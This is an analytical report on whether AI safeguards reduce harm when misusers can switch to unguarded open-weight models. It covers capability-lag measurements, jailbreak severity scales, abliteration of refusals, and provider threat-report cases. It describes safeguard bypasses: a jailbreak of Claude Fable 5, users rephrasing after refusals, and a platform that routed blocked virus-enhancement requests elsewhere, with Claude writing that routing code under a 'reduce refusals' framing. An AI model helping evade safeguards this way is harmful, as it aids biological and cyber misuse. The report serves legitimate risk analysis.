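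The users who moved were also more active, with a median trading volume of about $3,900, compared with about $390 for those who stayed. If misusers of AI behave similarly, the simple model overstates the protection because it treats everyone as equally dangerous. Suppose that each of the 60 people who switch would do 14 units of harm with the unguarded strong model, and each of the 40 who stay would do 4, with their other harms scaled in proportion. The preventable total is still 800 units, but the safeguard now prevents 380 instead of 500.

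In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that switching to a substitute was harder in the market for DDoS attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers can rent such attacks for a few dollars a month. In December 2022 police seized 49 web domains belonging to the largest services, about half of those then operating. Over half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but the new sites had 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had little measurable effect on attacks, though discussions in hacker forums suggested that the repeated raids had persuaded some operators to quit.

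Neither study gives a value of s for AI. The customers had already sought out an illegal service, so they were probably readier to switch than someone who misuses an ordinary chatbot on impulse. But police could shut the old sites and make customers look for new ones, and they have no comparable way to interrupt the use of a model people have already downloaded. The lost traffic suggests that making substitutes harder to find can help for a while, even when they still exist.

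### The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about marginal risk. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and their report led to a government order that made Anthropic suspend the model. According to Anthropic, the researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

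Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several of them found the same flaws, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution, and to none of the abilities that distinguish its strongest models.

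Anthropic's officials had made this case to the administration before the suspension, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and ran the comparison itself. It reported whether each model could produce the results but not how many attempts each needed, and a model that needs many more attempts is a poorer substitute.

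In the simple model, Anthropic's finding means that h0 equals h1 for these tasks. Even so, with s at 0.6, a safeguard prevents 320 units of harm when the substitute is just as good, and a complete bypass would remove all of that protection. The bypass adds no harm only if everyone who would use it would otherwise have switched to the substitute. This is plausible for skilled attackers, because someone patient enough to get past Fable 5's safeguards can also open an account with another provider. It becomes less plausible once a working prompt is public and unskilled people can copy it.

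### Scoring jailbreaks by what they add

Anthropic built the same comparison into the four-part scale for jailbreak severity that it proposed after the dispute. The first criterion, capability gain, is measured against existing tools, including weaker AI models, and the score is high only if the jailbreak considerably speeds up even experts. The other three criteria are breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A technique that works on the first try scores high for ease, and one already circulating online scores high for discoverability.

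Capability gain roughly corresponds to h1 − h0, while the last two criteria affect how many people can use the jailbreak. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic adds the four scores for an initial rating, but a zero for capability gain makes the whole rating zero. Capability gain can include savings in effort. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires. This partly answers the worry about the number of attempts, if evaluators measure effort as well as results.

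Late in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework for comment and advised against relying on it yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3, and that capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. The article's example of a low gain is a jailbreak that helps launch a DDoS attack, since attackers can already rent DDoS services. The Forum adds that a jailbreak scored zero is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should still handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security practice.

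### When small steps add up

Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum's baseline moves as models improve, so a zero in 2028 may correspond to a more dangerous ability than a zero in 2026. The same problem affects any decision to release a model or relax a safeguard on the grounds that it adds little to what is already available. Suppose developers release eight unguarded models in turn, and each raises the harm per misuser by one unit, so that it climbs from 2 to 10 over the series. If all 100 misusers move to the newest model each time, each release adds 100 units of harm, which its developer might call acceptable, but the eight releases together add 800.

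One reply is that the baseline should move because defences improve too. Finding the Log4Shell flaw, for instance, helps an attacker much less now than before the flaw became public. But a capability gain can fall to zero either because defenders have repaired the flaw, which reduces the danger, or because attackers have obtained other tools that exploit it equally well, which increases the danger. The score is the same in both cases, but Kapoor and colleagues' framework can distinguish them because it has the analyst examine defences separately from existing risk.

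Developers can also combine the comparison with fixed limits. Tse and colleagues use red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. They would set the triggers lower for open-weight models, since a hosted model's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards when a model could enable serious harm without them. Such limits stop the gradual increase only if developers keep to them when competitors don't. Some companies' policies allow adjustments when a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards.

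Misusers can choose among all companies' models, but each company sets safeguards only for its own. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that labs usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. When FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. A lab can therefore report real progress on safeguards with every version while misusers get the same help from a competitor's model.

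The choice of baseline matters most for the developer of the substitute. Suppose this developer improves its unguarded model until h0 rises from 7 to 10, giving it the same abilities as a hosted model. The proper baseline is the 7 that misusers could achieve in practice, because the hosted model's safeguard kept them from using its abilities. A developer that overlooked the safeguard might conclude that the release adds nothing. With 60 people switching, the release adds 180 units of harm, exactly the amount by which the hosted model's safeguard loses value. The figure would be smaller if some misuse already got past that safeguard, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to check how well a closed model's defences work before treating it as the safe alternative.

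## How far unguarded models trail the guarded ones

How much protection a safeguard keeps depends partly on h0, the harm a misuser could do with the best available substitute. Nobody can observe h0 directly, so researchers instead measure the capability lag between open-weight and hosted models. They give an open-weight model a test, find the earliest hosted model that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. For example, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was four months.

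This calculation gives the age of an ability when an open model matches it, which can be a poor guide to how long the newest hosted models will stay ahead. When GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview had already been far better than Opus 4.6 at hacking for two months, but the four-month lag does not reflect that.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 70 short hacking tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 suited people with one to three years in security, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight needed an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads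 and writes) per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

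In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have narrowed, though the newer figure comes from only two models. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the results to anything but hacking, or using them to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

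A few months can make a big difference to what a model can do. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 2^(4/4.7), or 1.8, times as long, and one seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, which increased their lead.

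### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, combines many tests into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, fitted so that the formula 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) best predicts how often each model succeeds at each task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%.

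By this method, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six. CAISI switched off the provider-side safeguards on the hosted models for these tests, so refusals would not hide what they could do. Some of its scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
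|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

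GLM-5.2 looks nearly equal on the science questions, where all four models score high, and far behind on ExploitBench. This difference between tests explains some of the contradictory claims about the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. Z.AI itself rated the model's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks have never been public and so can't have been in any model's training data.

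In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together. CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and awards points for each stage of an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws.

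In July, the best open model, Kimi K3, still trailed what a hosted model, Mythos Preview, could do in April. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten runs. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

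### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, on 14 August. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and found it almost level with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 runs (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. On one of Anthropic's own tests, which required taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0%.

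Z.AI compared GLM-5.3 with a newer model, Mythos 5, and got a less even result. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but clearly worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. These results are compatible with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so the open model had apparently caught up with Anthropic's model from April but not with its successor.

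That suggests a lag of about four months, which is also CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer lag, putting GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of 6–7 months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Six to seven months before August would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

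The security firm Irregular also found a larger gap than Anthropic did. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model in the firm's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate test with somewhat different scenarios. GLM-5.3 appears to be much closer to the best hosted models at building a single browser attack than at running a long operation across a network.

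### Biology and general ability

Measurements outside hacking are fewer and less direct. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, reported by The Next Web, covered biology as well as hacking. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count the same as a useful one.

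General science scores do not fill this gap. GLM-5.2 got 74.5% on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0–83.0% for the three hosted models in CAISI's table, so its knowledge is evidently close to theirs. But making a dangerous virus also requires laboratory work that goes wrong in ways no written question covers, and a model could trail by more or less in helping with that work than it does on written questions.

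Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 index points. By May 2026 its average for the period since January was four months, or 8 points, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the lag in general ability may have grown slightly while AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink, though neither change is large. On a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

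### Why the estimates differ

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also estimated the lag, using 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trail the best hosted models by 5.7 months. The firm estimates that hacking ability has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so by that measure open models could do tasks about half as long as the best hosted models could.

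| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Leading open models | Hacking | 5.7 |
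| Epoch AI | Leading open models | Overall | 4 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, because open models do relatively well on short, familiar problems and fall behind on long ones. The scoring method also matters. With partial credit, Kimi K3 earned more than two fifths of the leading models' score on ExploitBench, but it would have scored zero if only complete attacks had counted.

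Memorised code can also raise scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in open-source code, and that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may have recognised some of these flaws instead of discovering them, and recognising known flaws would not help an attacker looking for unknown ones. Hosted models can also memorise public code, so the effect on the lag is uncertain.

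Results vary with the equipment and budget that testers give a model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Results can also change when a test is repeated. Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten runs at first, and later in six of ten. Once a model scores near 100% on a test, the test can't measure how much better the model is. By May, AISI's short tasks had become too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

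The dates are also debatable. Selected organisations had Mythos Preview from April 2026, but the public could not use a comparable Claude model until June. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after announcing the model. The choice of dates can change a four-month lag by two months or more.

These estimates all compare what models can do, but a misuser can't always get that much from them. CAISI tested the hosted models without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face. For someone who can't get past those safeguards, GLM-5.2 is already the stronger hacking tool, because it refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks.

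### What equal ability costs

Open models are usually cheaper as well as less guarded. AISI compared the price of each open model with that of a Claude model on tasks that both solved every time. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about a forty-fifth of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A full-length run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

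These comparisons leave out harder tasks, where a weaker model may need many attempts. They also use developers' advertised prices for their own servers, where the developer can still watch for abuse. Someone who wants privacy has to rent or buy suitable machines. A model like GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, is too large for an ordinary home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the best hosted models by a year or less. A person limited to such a chip therefore faces a longer lag than a criminal group that can pay for a server.

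In November 2026, the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports an average of 73% for DeepSeek's open model and 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use. There was still a price difference, with an attack costing $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

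Low prices can make up for some lack of skill, because an attacker can afford more attempts. If a model completes an attack in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, the failures would probably set off alarms, so this works best on targets nobody is monitoring or on software the attacker can study in private.

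### Why the lag is short

A developer that follows the leader can avoid much of the expense of discovering which methods work, because it can start from published research and already knows that the goal is achievable. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to an Epoch AI analysis. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained R1, which other developers could follow.

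GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain without training a new model from scratch. Z.AI took the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an attack worked. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two months after that model's release, Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

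### Distillation and the dispute over its role

Developers who are behind can also narrow the gap faster through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A model trained on worked solutions to programming problems, for example, picks up some of the skill needed to write them.

Most of the original provider's safeguards do not carry over to a new model trained on its model's answers. Anthropic can block requests with a classifier on its servers, monitor use and ban accounts, but the new model inherits none of these protections. It can learn to refuse requests if the collected answers include refusals, but its developer can leave those out of the training data.

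A strict classifier can, however, limit which abilities get copied. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US president, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would include plenty of ordinary programming but little about attacks. If this is right, a provider's safeguards offer some protection against substitutes by keeping the most dangerous abilities out of the material that competitors can copy.

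The evidence also fits other explanations. A developer that put little effort into hacking ability would produce the same pattern without distillation. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 by July, which left little time to build the whole model on Fable 5. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 in a short final stage of training, or used older Claude models. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, since CAISI found it four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. If its ability came mainly from guarded American models, it would probably be weakest in hacking.

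Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American lead. This may be true of general ability, since hosted models answer most questions freely. The claim is less convincing for GLM-5.3's sudden progress in hacking, because Z.AI attributes that progress to practice on tasks and American providers block more in hacking than in any other field. Distillation could still have contributed to the earlier training that the practice built on. Stopping it would probably lengthen the lag, but developers with capable base models and good practice tasks would continue to catch up.

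### Models that companies have not released

A lag based on release dates leaves out models that companies have finished but not yet released. The true lag between the best hosted model and the best open one is therefore longer than the estimates, by however long the leading companies test their models or keep them for themselves. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, though Z.AI spent only two extra weeks testing GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

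The longer lag helps defenders only if they can use the hosted model in the meantime, as selected organisations could with Mythos Preview. If a company keeps a model internal, outside defenders don't benefit unless the company searches for flaws for them and reports what it finds.

### What would settle the question

A better test would give hosted and open models the same unpublished tasks, the same tools and the same budget in dollars, with the safeguards removed from both. The tasks would have to be hard enough that no model scores near 100%, and some would have to include active defenders. Testers would record when each hosted model was first ready for use inside its company, when outside defenders got access, and when anyone could download an open model that did as well. The true lag would be the time from the first date to the third, and defenders would have had the time from the second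 to the third to prepare.

For biology, the most useful test would involve people. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use a hosted model, an open model or only a search engine, and have them attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones. The three success rates would be rough proxies for h1, h0 and hb, so they would indicate how much protection a safeguard on the hosted model could provide.

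Testing the disputed effect of distillation would require a separate experiment. A developer could train two copies of one base model with the same computing power, adding a stronger model's answers to the training data of only one copy. The difference in their scores, converted into months, would show how much of the lag distillation can remove. Outsiders could determine whether a particular company relied on distillation only from its training records or the logs of the stronger model's provider.

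## Whether people who intend harm switch to unguarded models

In the simple model of switching, the remaining protection depends on s, the share of misusers who move to a substitute. Nobody has measured s for AI, but researchers have collected indirect evidence. Counts of the unguarded models on offer show how easy switching would be. Internet scans for computers that run open-weight models show that people do run these models. Studies of accounts that AI companies banned show how some misusers reacted when a company hindered them.

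### How many modified models exist

Most modified copies come from a procedure called abliteration, which changes an open-weight model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 when it searched for the term.

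Removing the safeguards has also become cheap. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation reprinted in the Irish Times, describes how reporters used a free tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The tool's developer told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

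Both figures come from the developer, and 13 million downloads does not mean 13 million people, since one person may try a dozen versions in an evening and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts. The number of listings probably also overstates the variety of models, because people often publish one modified model in several sizes and file formats.

Many of the real users have no harmful purpose. NPR's interviewees mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, and several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography. The evidence of worse intentions is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended the removal tool. The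 forum exchange comes closest to displacement, because someone suggested a substitute when a safeguard was in the way, but it is not known whether the first user took the advice.

According to the supply figures, a misuser who wants an unguarded model can find one in minutes and needs no skill to modify it, so difficulty of access is not a reason to stay with a guarded model. The remaining obstacles are those criminologists would expect, such as habit and weak motivation, and the cost of running a model good enough for the task.

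### What people run on their own machines

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* gives a rare view of open-weight models in use. The security company and Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet, spent 293 days looking for machines that were running Ollama and had been left open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for using models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

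The researchers tried to judge purpose from the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they could read these prompts in roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of the readable ones could enable harm such as hacking, scams, hate speech or, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed. The full share would be 7.5% if the unreadable prompts were similar, but this can't be checked. SentinelOne also counted 201 machines with standard "uncensored" prompts that remove guardrails, about 0.1% of the total, and calls that count a lower bound.

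A prompt alone does not show whether anyone committed a crime. Someone with an abliterated model, for example, needs no special instructions to make it cooperate. A careful criminal would also be unlikely to leave a machine open to strangers, so the scan probably missed the people who matter most. The user may also be someone other than the owner. SentinelOne warns that attackers can send work to these machines for free while the owners pay for the electricity, which would suit spam, phishing and disinformation.

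The machines mostly ran small models, most often with 8 to 14 billion parameters, a size ordinary hardware can run. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. Such models can write a convincing phishing email but are far too weak for a long attack on a company network. The share of misusers who switch may therefore be high for easy tasks and low for hard ones. If so, a single value of s for all misuse would be misleading. The scans also ended before GLM-5.2 gave attackers a stronger reason to switch.

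### Misusers who stayed with guarded models

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to romance scams. Many of the people it describes went to great trouble to keep using Claude.

A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use Claude on a customer's account, to attack European political parties and media for a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Bangladeshi producer of fake news rotated through 29 accounts. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. OpenAI says Russian propagandists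 were similarly persistent, using VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach ChatGPT because the company does not offer it in Russia.

These people could have downloaded an open-weight model for at least the easier parts of their work. Instead, they stole or disguised their access to hosted models, which suggests that they found those models better or more convenient. But Anthropic points out that stolen keys also provide computing power at someone else's expense, make the activity look like the victim's, and can be resold.

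People who met a refusal often tried again on the same model. When Claude declined to name real people as militants for a Russian-aligned propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, the operator changed the story to rely on anonymous sources. In China, a user linked to the security services got past a refusal and obtained guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police "control". A second attempt takes seconds, so people may well try that before looking for another model, and they have no need to switch if it works.

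### Misusers who used several models

The clearest case of switching after a refusal is in biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, some with links to military institutions, in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that the researchers disliked Claude's blocks and had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

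Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the requests. The operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and a test checked that Claude never received requests it would reject. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Meanwhile, Claude continued to help edit the chikungunya research.

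The developer of this platform set up the switch once for all the researchers using it, so they did not have to choose it or even know that a request had gone to another model. The developer kept Claude for whatever it would do and used a substitute for the rest, a mixture that the simple model of switching leaves out. The substitute was another company's hosted model, so that company could still have blocked the requests. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected labs.

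In a second case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments switched to weaker Claude models because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger ones. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have offered, so the safeguard still had an effect. Anthropic could not see whether the researcher also used another company's model.

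The other three biological cases involved little or no blocking, so the users had little reason to leave. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers in the five cases intended harm. Their behaviour shows how determined professionals react to a block, but terrorists might react differently.

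Other misusers combined models because each was good at something different. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models. One was a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to work on automated phishing they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again said that people may use different models at different stages of an operation.

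Anthropic found a network of more than 20 fake dating apps that used several AI models. Claude wrote messages as invented women and men, a small model from another company suggested replies for the scheme's human workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. Nothing suggests that the operators combined models because one had refused a request, but a ban by one provider would have disrupted only part of the scheme.

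Some people built a tool with a guarded model and ran it with an unguarded one. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted further development but left the system working. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences and connected it to a self-hosted model.

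### The misusers whom providers never see

A provider can investigate only the people who use its service. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts belonged to people who chose Claude and were caught, so the study could not include hackers who worried about monitoring and used an open-weight model from the start.

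Suppose a provider catches half of the misusers who stay. It would catch 20 if there were 40 misusers and none left, and also 20 if there were 100 and 60 left. Its threat reports could be identical in both cases, even though s, the share of misusers who leave, is 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

Providers learn about switching mainly when someone returns, uses two services at once or attracts another company's attention. For example, after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation that produced fake grassroots posts. The reports therefore include many people who partly switched and almost nobody who left for good. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and novel, so the proportions in its reports are unreliable even for the people it caught.

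Still, the reports show that s is below 1 and that some of the people who stay are skilled. Anthropic's report describes a Claude user who ran a spying campaign against Ukrainian and European officials, which Anthropic links to the suspected Russian state group Midnight Blizzard. According to Saxe, Google has documented attackers who use AI to write one-off programs during an operation. He expects open models to also let attackers find unknown software flaws in private. If he is right, some attackers who now appear in providers' records will disappear from them but will be no less active.

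### GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings

If many attackers were only waiting for a strong model without effective safeguards, attacks should have risen after one became available. The release of GLM-5.3 tested this prediction, since the model came close to Mythos Preview at building browser attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to it |
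| June | Z.AI releases GLM-5.2 |
| July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3, and publishes the weights about two weeks later |
| Around early October | Lambert writes that little seems to have changed |
| Mid to late October | Developers and researchers disclose a wave of critical software flaws |
| 30 October | Lambert partly revises his view |

In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and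 more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users.

More than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of a major change. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected existing trends to accelerate, but nothing more. He wrote that the people who had predicted unprecedented harm from open models had made a claim that events could disprove and were "set up to be wrong".

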